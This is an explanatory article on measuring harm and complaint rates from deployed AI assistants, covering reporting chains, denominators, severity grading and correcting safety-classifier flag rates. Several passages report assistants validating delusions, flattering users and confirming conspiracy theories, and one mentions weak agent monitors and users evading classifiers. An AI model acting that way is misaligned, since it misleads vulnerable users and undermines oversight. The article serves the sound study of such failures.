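# Measuring harm incidence and complaint rates from deployed AI assistants

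## Complaints, incidents, appeals and classifier flags as evidence about behavior rules

Companies that build AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, write instructions for how the assistant should act. A behavior rule is one of these instructions, covering one kind of situation, and a rule set is all the rules in force for an assistant at one time. Once an assistant is in public use, records of problems accumulate: automatic flags on conversations, complaints from users, appeals against account bans, and published accounts of incidents. Developers, regulators and researchers want to use these records to judge whether the rules work and whether one rule set works better than another. This is difficult because the number of complaints or flags depends on many things other than the rules.

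### What a behavior rule looks like

OpenAI's published rule set, the *Model Spec* (2025), has a rule headed "Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania". Under this rule, the assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm. When a user mentions suicide, it should convey that the user is not alone and that people and resources can help, and it should always advise seeking immediate help if the danger is imminent. The rule also applies when a user only hints at suicide. In one sample exchange, a user who has lost a job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The compliant reply voices concern and points to a crisis line, while the non-compliant one offers sympathy and then names hardware stores.

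A companion rule guards against the opposite mistake by saying the assistant should never change the subject or quit a conversation about mental health. An assistant breaks this rule if it says it would rather talk about something else, or if it curtly states that it isn't a therapist and gives a hotline number. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to show care and compassion while pointing the user to helplines, professionals, or trusted friends and family.

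Rules also differ in whether they can be overridden. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, from defaults, which they can. The self-harm rule is a hard rule, and its companion rule is a default. To judge whether a response broke a default, a reviewer therefore has to know what instructions the assistant was given, and a single complaint or flag may not include them.

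A violation is an assistant response that breaks a behavior rule. A harm is a bad outcome for a person that an assistant's response contributed to. Either can occur without the other. A user may get the hardware-store answer and never act on it, and a response that follows a poor rule may still contribute to a death.

Two rule sets are hard to compare by their violation counts because each defines a violation differently. A stricter set can produce more violations from the same conversations. For example, OpenAI attributes a small part of its newer models' better compliance scores to having measured older models against more recent policies. Harm does not depend on how the rules are worded, so it is a better measure than violations, though it is much harder to observe.

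Incidence is the number of new harms or violations in a period, divided by the amount of use in that period. Prevalence is the share of messages, conversations or users in a period that show a given feature. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. This is the prevalence of a risky situation, not an estimate of how many people ChatGPT harmed.

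### Why test results are not enough

Developers compare rule sets before release by giving the same prompts to an assistant trained on each. This controlled comparison has advantages, but the result depends heavily on which conversations go into the test.

Anthropic tested how its model Claude Opus 4.5 handles conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk, and 86% of the time in longer, multi-turn scenarios. It responded appropriately 91% of the time when it took over real conversations partway through, after older models had sometimes handled them badly. The failure rate for one model on one topic therefore ranged from 1.4% to 14%, depending on the test. None of these figures is the rate at which Claude fails its actual users, which depends on the mix of conversations they have. Anthropic also ran the tests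 without the standing instructions that Claude receives in the live product.

OpenAI chose its own test conversations because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Its figures allow a rough check on how well tests predict the size of an improvement. On conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, an update to its GPT-5 model cut the share of failing responses in the automated test from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%. In live traffic OpenAI estimated a drop of 65%. On suicide and self-harm the test showed a fall from 23% to 9%, or about 61%, and the live estimate was again 65%. So the test overstated the gain on one topic and came close on the other, and without a live figure nobody could have said which was which. (The live figures are OpenAI's own estimates under its own classification scheme, and they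 count violations, not harms.)

Some failures hardly appear until many people use a product for a long time. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes one in which ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but eventually give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages. A test made of short exchanges would miss this. The rules also keep changing. OpenAI has since added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, and people will want to compare the periods before and after each such change.

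### Four kinds of record

A safety classifier is a small AI model that scans conversations and flags text resembling what the developer trained it to detect. Anthropic's classifier for suicide and self-harm responds to the topic of a conversation, including in fiction, and a flag triggers a banner with helplines. OpenAI also uses classifiers to block assistant responses that go against the model's safety training.

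Users who dislike a response or find it alarming can click a thumbs-down or write to the company. Other people can also raise concerns. Anthropic's protocol for conversations about suicide mentions third-party referrals alongside user reports as ways the company learns of problems that its automated detection did not flag.

The company issues bans, and users file appeals against them. Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service and sign-ups from unsupported countries among the grounds for a ban. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), published by Anthropic, gives a figure of 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026. This figure does not count Claude's mistakes, because a usage policy applies to the people who use an assistant, while behavior rules apply to the assistant itself.

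Most incident reports come from outsiders, usually after an event serious enough to reach a newspaper, a court or a regulator. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving AI and children, found that every account came through a third party, such as a journalist or a litigant, rather than directly from a child. Some laws also require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but these requirements are narrow.

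### From a conversation to a complaint

A complaint about a harm arrives only at the end of a sequence of events, and one can write the expected number of such complaints as a product:

complaints = conversations × P(risky situation) × P(bad response) × P(harm) × P(recognition) × P(report)

Each P is a probability given that everything before it has happened. P(bad response) is the chance that the assistant responds badly once a risky situation has arisen. Bad responses include those that a poor rule allows, because otherwise the chain would leave out harm caused by the rule itself. P(recognition) is the chance that someone, such as the user or a parent, realizes that harm took place and that the assistant had a part in it. P(report) is the chance that this person then tells the company.

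The product of the first three probabilities is the incidence of harm per conversation. The product of the last two is the reporting rate, the share of harms that someone reports through a given channel. The complaint rate, which is complaints divided by the amount of use, is therefore incidence times reporting rate. This formula leaves out the complaints people make when no harm occurred, such as those about a needless refusal.

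Suppose a developer replaces one rule set with a better one. The figures below are invented, and the counts are per 100,000 conversations.

| Link in the chain | Old rule set | New rule set |
|---|---|---|
| A risky situation arises | 1%, so 1,000 | 1%, so 1,000 |
| The assistant responds badly | 10%, so 100 | 5%, so 50 |
| Harm follows | 20%, so 20 | 20%, so 10 |
| Someone recognizes the harm | 10%, so 2 | 20%, so 2 |
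| That person reports it | 20%, so 0.4 | 30%, so 0.6 |

The new rules halve the number of bad responses, and harm falls from 20 to 10 per 100,000 conversations. In the same months, however, news stories about chatbots and suicide lead more families to look through old conversations, and the developer moves its report button to a more visible place, so the reporting rate triples from 2% to 6%. Complaints rise from 0.4 to 0.6 per 100,000, and anyone who judged the two rule sets by complaints would wrongly conclude that the new one was 50% worse.

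A larger sample does not help, because the developer still would not know the reporting rate. With ten million conversations under each rule set, the developer would receive about 40 complaints under the first and about 60 under the second. If complaints arrive independently, chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of about 10, so the rise would be only suggestive. With a hundred million conversations under each, the counts would be about 400 and 600 and the standard deviation about 32. The rise would then look beyond doubt, but the conclusion drawn from it would still be wrong.

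Public health agencies have long dealt with this problem. *The burden of legionnaires’ disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017*, a study of a form of pneumonia, pictures the known cases as the top of a pyramid, made up only of patients who sought care, were correctly diagnosed and had their case properly reported. If the probability of passing from one level to the next is x, the study multiplies by 1/x to estimate the level below. In the invented example, a reporting rate of 2% means multiplying 0.4 by 50, which recovers the 20 harms, and a rate of 6% means multiplying 0.6 by about 16.7, which recovers the 10.

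Another study, *Disease Burden of 32 Infectious Diseases in the Netherlands, 2007-2011*, divides missed cases into two groups. Some sick people never contact a health service, and others do but are misdiagnosed or drop out of the reporting system. An assistant's developer can miss cases in both ways, since some users may never complain, and the complaints that arrive may be put in the wrong category or go no further than the support desk.

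The four kinds of record concern different links in the chain. A classifier that scans user messages helps show how often risky situations arise. One that scans responses gives more direct evidence about the rules. In the example, it would show bad responses falling from 100 to 50, which is the right direction, as long as its error rates stayed the same. Complaints and most incident reports arise at the end of the chain, and these reports are filtered further because the harm must also interest a reporter, a lawyer or an official.

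Users' ratings reflect a harm only if users recognize it, so ratings can be badly misleading here. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, which roughly means leaving the person less in command of their own judgment. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The study measured potential and does not prove that users were harmed, but a developer who treated good ratings as a sign of safety would wrongly judge these conversations safer than average.

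Bans and appeals fit the chain least well. A ban removes a user, so it may reduce the number of risky situations without changing how the assistant responds. An appeal concerns a possible mistake in the company's enforcement. Such a mistake harms the person locked out, but the chain omits this harm because it covers only harm from a response.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) reduce the chain for public records to three factors: how much people use a system, how often a given amount of use leads to harm, and how likely anyone is to observe and report that harm. A raw count of incidents mixes all three. Their remedy begins with defining precisely what to count. In their example on chatbots and self-harm, they ask in how many conversations with at-risk users the system encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.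 This count covers the assistant's responses but not what happened to the users afterwards.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three factors, but the two papers share several authors, so their agreement is not independent support. It also gives self-driving cars as an example of better data. Companies that test them on public roads in California must file collision reports, and the state has records of the miles driven, so an analyst can compute collisions per mile. Public data on chatbots includes no compulsory record of ordinary harms and no full count of conversations. A developer has the conversation counts for its own product, but it still sees little of what happens to users after a conversation ends.

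The chain creates four difficulties. First, base rates are unclear. Mental distress exists in every society, so some users would have come to the same harm without the assistant, and a count of bad outcomes does not show how many. Second, harms go unreported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* argues that this problem is worst for slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, because they rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. Third, even when a harm is well documented, it may be unclear which rule was at fault, or whether any was, because training can fail to instil a sound rule and other parts of the product also affect what the user sees. Fourth, a harm that a rule prevented leaves no record. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of failures by AI agents, acknowledges this gap in its own data, since people seldom report controls that worked.

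## Defining the harm and choosing what to divide by

A harm rate is a fraction, and an analyst has to define both parts before counting. The numerator depends on which events count as harm and how serious they must be. The denominator depends on whether the analyst counts messages, conversations or people, and on whether it includes all of them or only those to which the relevant rule applies. Developers make these choices differently, so two published percentages about the same subject may measure different things.

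### What counts as an event

Suppose a user tells an assistant that a neighbor must be spying on him through his television, since the screen flickers and he hears clicks. The assistant replies that this is entirely possible and that he should unplug the set at once. An analyst could count four different events in this exchange.

| Event | In this example | What the analyst needs to see |
|---|---|---|
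| Risky situation | The user describes a belief that may be a symptom of illness | The user's messages |
| Violation | The assistant agrees, although a rule forbids it to encourage delusions | The reply, and the rules and instructions in force |
| Potential harm | The reply could strengthen a false belief | The whole conversation, and a judgment about where it could lead |
| Actual harm | The user confronts the neighbor and gets into legal trouble | What happened after the reply |

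Risky situations are the easiest to count because users reveal them in their messages. They are also the least informative about the rules, because most of them begin outside the conversation.

Violation counts are less objective than they look, because they depend partly on who does the grading. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists grade more than 1,800 responses to users in serious distress, the experts agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. If half the responses were desirable, chance agreement would be 50%. A comparison of two rule sets should use the same graders for both, preferably without telling them which rule set produced each response.

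*Who's in Charge?*, the study of disempowerment in conversations with Claude, mainly measures potential harm. Its researchers wanted to know whether conversations lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, so they mostly rated whether a conversation could have such an effect. They compare this to a visit to a doctor, who controls the prescription and shapes how patients understand their own health. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but whether patients are actually disempowered depends on how the doctor acts.

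The event also needs clear limits. The same study does not count role-play as a distortion of reality when the user knows it is role-play, whereas Anthropic's live classifier for suicide and self-harm flags fiction too. The study also excludes conversations in which the user shows malicious intent, on the ground that an assistant should not empower such a user. That makes sense for a study of disempowerment, but an analyst who used the same method to measure harm in general would miss harm to other people, such as someone the user planned to stalk.

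### Grading severity

*Who's in Charge?* grades conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, the grade is mild if the assistant flatters the user or lets a small factual error pass, moderate if it validates a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion or gives fabricated information. The grading instructions use the television case as an example of moderate. In one of their severe examples, a user wants to invest his life savings, and the assistant praises his method of predicting the price of Bitcoin from the phases of the moon.

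Besides the assistant's words, the grade depends on the stakes and how often the problem recurs, which raise it, and on whether the user pushes back, which lowers it. For the other two kinds of distortion, the levels mostly describe the user. Action distortion potential, for instance, is severe when someone hands over many decisions in many areas of life. The number of severe conversations can therefore rise because users bring weightier questions or argue less, even if the assistant behaves as before.

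Analysts should report the number of harms at each severity level before combining them into one weighted score, because the choice of weight can decide which set of rules looks better. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old rules lead to 100 mild and 10 severe harms per million conversations, and the new rules to 60 mild and 14 severe. If one severe harm counts as much as 5 mild ones, the old rules score 150 and the new rules 130, so the new rules look better. If it counts as much as 20, the scores are 300 and 340, and the new rules look worse. The scores are equal at a weight of 10. Data cannot settle the weight, because it is a value judgment about how many mild harms are as bad as one severe harm. Separate counts let readers apply their own weights and see that severe harms rose from 10 to 14 per million, which the single score hides.

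OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a set of test conversations scored with weights. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, each good or bad behavior carries a value between minus 10 and 10, depending on its clinical importance. This is a reasonable way to score a test, but it would be risky for a harm rate because simply adding up the points lets a warm tone make up for a missed emergency.

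### Messages, conversations or users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how often three kinds of risky situation arise in ChatGPT, each as a share of users and as a share of messages.

| Situation | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
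| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user figures are higher because a single message can be enough to count a person, while all of that person's ordinary messages add to the message total. The share of users is seven times the share of messages for psychosis and mania, and five times for emotional attachment. For suicide it is three times, but this ratio means little because the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure does not. Adding up the user figures could count some people more than once, since one person can show signs of more than one problem.

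The best unit to divide by depends on how the harm happens. Suppose each reply in a risky conversation has a 1% chance of being bad, independently of the others. A conversation with 50 replies then has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of containing at least one bad reply. A developer could truthfully report a failure rate of 1% per reply or about 40% per conversation for the same assistant. If one bad reply is enough to do harm, the conversation or the user is the better unit.

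A rule can also change how many messages or conversations are counted. An assistant that follows OpenAI's rule against quitting conversations about mental health keeps distressed users talking, so the share of messages about suicide may rise even if no more people are at risk. Reminders to take a break may increase the number of conversations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. If some of these teenagers return and open a new chat, one conversation becomes two, and the harm rate per conversation falls even though no one is safer.

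Counting users per week avoids both problems, but it treats a person who asks one question the same as a person who chats all evening. According to the same article, teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours straight. If safeguards weaken in long conversations, as OpenAI has acknowledged, that small group may bear much of the risk, and an average over all users would hardly show it. A developer worried about long conversations should publish a separate rate for heavy users.

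### All traffic, or only where the rule applies

A rate of bad responses across all traffic is the product of two other rates:

bad responses ÷ all conversations = (risky conversations ÷ all conversations) × (bad responses ÷ risky conversations)

For simplicity, the formula counts at most one bad response per conversation. The rate on the left measures the total burden, which matters to a public health agency. The last factor measures how the assistant behaves when the rule applies, so it is the one for judging the rule. In the invented example above, the old rule set produced 100 bad responses in 1,000 risky conversations, a failure rate of 10%. Across all 100,000 conversations, the rate was 0.1%.

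OpenAI's prevalence figures correspond to the first factor on the right, because they count a user who mentions a suicide plan whether ChatGPT answers well or badly. For the second factor, OpenAI reports the percentage by which bad responses fell in live traffic, but not their level before or after the drop.

Without that level, nobody can work out how many people received a bad response. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applies the 0.15% to 800 million weekly users and gets 1.2 million people a week whose conversations indicate suicidal plans. The published estimates are compatible with ChatGPT answering 1% of these people badly, which would be 12,000 people a week, or 10%, which would be 120,000.

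As of October 2026, OpenAI's estimates from a year earlier appear to be the latest of their kind. In August, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used OpenAI's 0.15% figure, but applied it to 900 million users and arrived at more than 1.35 million people. The extra 150,000 come entirely from growth in users, because nobody had measured the share again. Even a new measurement might not show whether the share had fallen, since OpenAI warned that later figures may not be directly comparable as its definitions and tools change.

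More recent publications mostly report tests, in which the developer or evaluator chooses the denominator. MentalHealthBench consists of 1,215 synthetic conversations, 28.3% of them emergencies. It comes with a warning, reported by Diario TI, that its mix of topics does not match how often they come up in ChatGPT. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that newer models follow its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Both percentages are rates among conversations where the rule applies. That is the right kind of denominator for judging a rule, but the results cover only the conversations that OpenAI chose to simulate.

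Outside evaluators can use such a denominator to compare companies. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported results from more than 50,000 conversations it had simulated between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. A developer who decided that the self-harm rule doesn't cover fiction would therefore remove some of the harder cases from the denominator and report a lower failure rate.

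The assistant's own replies should not determine which conversations enter the denominator. If new rules make the assistant offer a helpline at any hint of distress, and the developer's classifier treats any conversation containing a helpline number as risky, the count of risky conversations might grow from 1,000 to 1,500 while the number of bad responses stays at 100. The failure rate would then fall from 10% to 6.7%. The developer can avoid this by classifying the situation from the user's messages alone, ideally those sent before the reply under study, because later messages are partly a reaction to what the assistant said.

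### Comparing users with the general population

Whether 0.15% of users in a week is high or low depends on how common suicidal thoughts are in the general population. Platformer sets OpenAI's estimates beside a figure from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group: 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. At first sight, this suggests that ChatGPT's users are in far better mental health than young Americans.

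However, one figure covers a week and the other a year. Take a fixed group of people who use ChatGPT every week. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%. If different people did so each week, it would be 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%. The weekly figure alone does not show where the yearly share falls between 0.15% and 7.8%. Converting the survey figure into a weekly one is just as uncertain. If everyone in the 12.6% had such thoughts in only one week of the year, about 0.24% of young Americans would have them in an average week. If they had them every week, the weekly share would be the full 12.6%.

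Besides covering different periods, the two figures count different things. The survey figure covers serious thoughts of suicide, while OpenAI's counts only users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The populations also differ, since the survey figure is for Americans aged 18 to 25 and OpenAI's is for ChatGPT users worldwide. Finally, everyone in the survey sample was asked about suicidal thoughts, while OpenAI sees only what people choose to type, which could skew the comparison in either direction. NPR reports that Sophie Rottenberg shared her struggles with ChatGPT for months before she died by suicide in 2025, while her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Other people might admit such thoughts in an anonymous survey but never mention them to a chatbot.

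Asking users and similar non-users the same questions about the same week would give a fairer comparison. Even then, a higher rate of distress among users would not prove that the assistant caused it, because people in distress may seek out the assistant. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that chatbots are free, nonjudgmental and available at any hour, which makes them appealing to people who feel they are a burden to others.

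The problem mainly affects counts of distress and actual harm. A violation has no base rate outside the assistant, because only the assistant can commit one. This is a practical reason to count violations even though harm matters more.

### Potential and actual harm in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* goes further than OpenAI's estimates because it rates what happens in the conversation and also looks for signs of consequences. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer version of Claude, between December 12 and 19, 2025. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that clearly had no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work. A larger and more expensive model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the remaining 110,233 conversations (7.35% of the sample) for severity.

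Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140 of them. Those 1,140 would make up about 1% of the conversations that passed the first stage. The researchers rightly divide by all conversations, because the first stage was designed to reduce computation and does not define a kind of use that anyone wants to know about. They calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations.

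Where the potential for any of the three distortions was moderate or severe, Claude Opus 4.5 also looked for signs that the distortion had occurred, such as regret or action based on a false belief. It found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations, or about 720. Some users in these conversations had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of conspiracy theories that Claude had validated. It found actual action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, including some in which people sent a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The study found no actual value judgment distortion.

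The search for real distortion also covered conversations with moderate potential, so many of the 720 cases may come from that group. Dividing 0.048% by 0.076% therefore does not show that 63% of the severe cases led to real distortion.

The researchers call their estimates of actual disempowerment a likely lower bound, because they could see only one conversation at a time. Someone who follows bad advice and regrets it a week later may never tell Claude. Others do not notice that anything went wrong. Most users with signs of actual reality distortion still held the false belief and expressed no regret.

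This argument holds for missed cases, but the figure is a lower bound only if there are few false alarms. The researchers adjusted their instructions for detecting actual distortion until the results matched their own judgment on a handful of examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many spurious detections in the larger dataset, but they did not measure a false alarm rate. The classifier found actual distortion in about 5 of every 10,000 conversations, so 2 or 3 false alarms per 10,000 would account for about half the result. The published 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052% reflects only sampling error, not classifier error.

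The appendix compares Claude Opus 4.5's severity grades with those of a human labeler, who graded 50 conversations on seven scales. Three scales cover the kinds of distortion, and four cover conditions that may make it more likely, such as a user's vulnerability or attachment to the assistant. The two grades matched exactly in 74.29% of the 350 cases and were at most one level apart in 96.29%. Even a one-level difference can move a conversation between moderate and severe, and so into or out of the 0.076%.

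To check the first stage, the researchers ran both stages on 5,000 conversations. The smaller model wrongly discarded 11.70% of those that the larger model rated as having moderate or severe potential for distortion. Both checks used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which differ from ordinary traffic. The smaller model discarded 78.4% of the rated conversations, compared with about 93% of the main sample, so it may wrongly discard a different share of cases in ordinary use. The researchers say their method gives a broad picture, not a precise measurement.

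### When the mix of topics changes

Overall rates also depend on what people talk about. In the same study, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The rate was about 5% for health and wellness and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

A simplified example, with partly invented figures, shows how this can mislead. Suppose that relationship conversations have a rate of 8% and all others a rate of 1%, and that relationships make up 10% of traffic. The overall rate is:

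0.10 × 8% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.7%

If relationships grow to 15% of traffic and the assistant behaves exactly as before, the overall rate becomes:

0.15 × 8% + 0.85 × 1% = 2.05%

The rate has risen by about a fifth only because users asked about different topics. A developer who had introduced new rules in between might attribute the rise to those rules.

The remedy is to calculate a separate rate for each topic and combine the rates with the same weights in both periods. Epidemiologists call this direct standardization and often use it to compare populations with different age distributions. In the example, weights of 10% and 90% give a rate of 1.7% in both periods, so the false increase disappears.

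Fixed weights can also show an improvement that the overall rate hides. Suppose the new rules had cut the relationship rate from 8% to 6% while relationships grew to 15% of traffic. The unadjusted rate would be 0.15 × 6% + 0.85 × 1% = 1.75%, slightly worse than the original 1.7%. With the original weights, it would be 0.10 × 6% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.5%, a clear improvement.

When some topics improve and others get worse, the choice of weights can determine whether the combined rate rises or falls. If the relationship rate fell from 8% to 6% but the rate for everything else rose from 1% to 1.3%, the combined rate would rise from 1.7% to 1.77% under the original weights. With weights of 15% and 85%, it would fall from 2.05% to about 2.01%. A developer should therefore choose the weights before looking at the results, and publish the rate for each topic alongside the combined one.

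*Who's in Charge?* classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over that period. The riskiest topics also grew as a share of these conversations, but that doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rates went up within those topics too.

That could have happened without the assistant getting worse. Within a single topic, users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart, and fixed topic weights would not separate them either. An analyst could divide each topic further by how vulnerable the users seem, but vulnerability is visible only when users reveal it, and their willingness to do so may itself have changed.

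## Turning safety classifier flags into harm rates

A safety classifier scores each message or conversation, and the system flags everything above a threshold that the developer picks. The hit rate is the share of traffic that gets flagged, rightly or wrongly. A developer can easily measure it every day, but for a rare harm it can be several times higher than the actual harm rate, and it can rise while the harm rate falls.

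### Flags that trigger action and flags that measure

In production, a flag usually triggers an action, such as a blocked reply, a helpline banner or an account review. Engineers set the threshold according to how much damage a mistake would do. A helpline banner can have a low threshold because showing one needlessly does little damage, but a ban needs a high one because a wrongful ban locks a person out. Engineers may also move the threshold when a new kind of abuse appears or reviewers fall behind, which changes how often the classifier flags content.

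A blocked reply never reaches the user, so it cannot harm them. If the number of blocked replies rises, the assistant may be drafting more bad replies, or the classifier may be catching more of them. A harm rate has to count the bad replies that reached users, which are the ones the blocking classifier did not flag.

A flag used for measurement does not trigger enforcement, such as removing a post or suspending an account. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, the image-sharing site. Every day the system samples content that users viewed, and a language model labels each item against the written policy. The team uses these labels to estimate the share of views that went to violating content. The enforcement classifiers' scores help decide which items to sample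 but do not serve as labels, so a new enforcement threshold does not shift the estimate. The developer of an assistant could run the same kind of system on conversations.

### What moves the hit rate

Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it leaves unflagged. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations contain a harmful response, a true rate of 0.1%. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% flags 900 of them. If its specificity is 99.5%, it also flags 0.5% of the 999,000 harmless conversations, or 4,995. In total it flags 5,895 conversations, a hit rate of 0.59%, which is almost six times the true rate. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is 900 ÷ 5,895, or about 15%. Most of the flags are false because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1.

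The same classifier might give the following results at other thresholds. The error rates are invented, and every row has 1,000 true cases.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 99.9% | 800 | 999 | 0.18% | 44% |
| Medium | 90% | 99.5% | 900 | 4,995 | 0.59% | 15% |
| Low | 97% | 98% | 970 | 19,980 | 2.1% | 5% |

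If new behavior rules halve the harm to 500 cases, the classifier at the medium threshold flags 450 of these and about 4,998 harmless conversations, so the hit rate falls only from 0.59% to 0.54%. If specificity also falls to 99.4% in the same months, the hit rate rises to 0.64%, even though the harm has halved.

A new version of the classifier can easily cause a slip of that size, and so can a change in what people write. If more users ask for help with crime fiction, more harmless conversations look harmful and specificity falls. If users who want forbidden help learn which words trigger the classifier and avoid them, sensitivity falls and the hit rate drops with no gain in safety.

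High overall accuracy is weak evidence that a classifier detects harm, since one that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of the conversations in the example. Accuracy also depends on how researchers choose the test items. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of psychological risk factors in chatbot responses, compared a language model's labels with those of one human annotator and found 92.4% agreement across 2,959 labels. Because positives were rare, the researchers selected responses to include enough of them, and they warn that the figure is not an estimate of accuracy in the whole population.

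A flag rate near zero can also mislead. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checks AI agents handling transactions in live use, and finds that its recall is only about 0.2. The study concludes that with a checker this weak, a flag rate near zero gives no information about how often the agents fail.

### Correcting the hit rate

If the developer knows both error rates, it can work backwards from the hit rate to the share of conversations that are true cases:

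hit rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (hit rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.000895 / 0.895 = 0.001, the true rate of 0.1%.

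A small error in the assumed specificity can cause a large error in the estimate, because the numerator is a small difference between larger numbers. Suppose the true specificity is 99.4% but the developer assumes 99.5%. The hit rate is then 0.69%, and the formula returns 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If the true specificity is 99.6%, the formula returns slightly less than zero. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. If the true sensitivity is 80% but the developer assumes 90%, the estimate is 0.09% instead of 0.10%.

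The correction has produced impossible results in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to AI systems that recommend products and films. For the films, the specificity estimate was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest normally report the measured rate without the correction. They apply it when the false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the labeler's bias approaches the smallest change they want to detect. In the example above, the false positive rate is 0.5% and the measured rate is 0.59%, so the correction is necessary but also least reliable. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% would make about half of the flags false at a true prevalence of 0.1%.

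The error rates must also use the same unit as the hit rate. *Catching One in Five* measured sensitivity per pattern of failure but its hit rate per turn of conversation, so it treats its corrected figures only as illustrations. Sensitivity measured per conversation can't be used to correct a hit rate measured per message.

### Labeling conversations by hand

To learn the classifier's error rates, people have to read conversations and decide which are true cases. The simplest method is to draw a random sample, but a sample of 10,000 conversations from the example would contain only about ten true cases. If the classifier flagged nine of those ten, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%.

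It is more efficient to sample flagged and unflagged conversations separately. Reviewers might label 2,000 of the 5,895 flagged conversations and 8,000 of the 994,105 unflagged ones. The flagged sample gives the precision, and the unflagged sample gives the miss rate, the share of unflagged conversations that are true cases. The developer can then estimate prevalence without knowing sensitivity or specificity:

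prevalence = hit rate × precision + (1 − hit rate) × miss rate

With the true values this is 0.59% × 15.3% + 99.41% × 0.01%, or 0.09% + 0.01%.

A developer who labels only flagged conversations learns nothing about the 100 missed cases. Even reviewers who label 8,000 unflagged conversations should expect to find about one missed case or none. If they find none, the data are still compatible with up to about 370 missed cases among the 994,105 unflagged conversations. The developer could then report that the harm rate is about 0.09% and probably no higher than 0.13%.

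Reviewers can find more missed cases by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 20,000 unflagged conversations scored close to the threshold and contain 80 of the missed cases, while the other 974,105 contain 20. Reviewers label 4,000 from each group. In the high-scoring group they read one conversation in five and find about 16 cases, which gives an estimate of 80. In the low-scoring group each labeled conversation represents about 244, and reviewers will usually find no cases. About one time in twelve they will find one, which raises the estimate for both groups combined from 80 to 324. The method is right on average, but a single label in the low-scoring group can account for most of the estimate.

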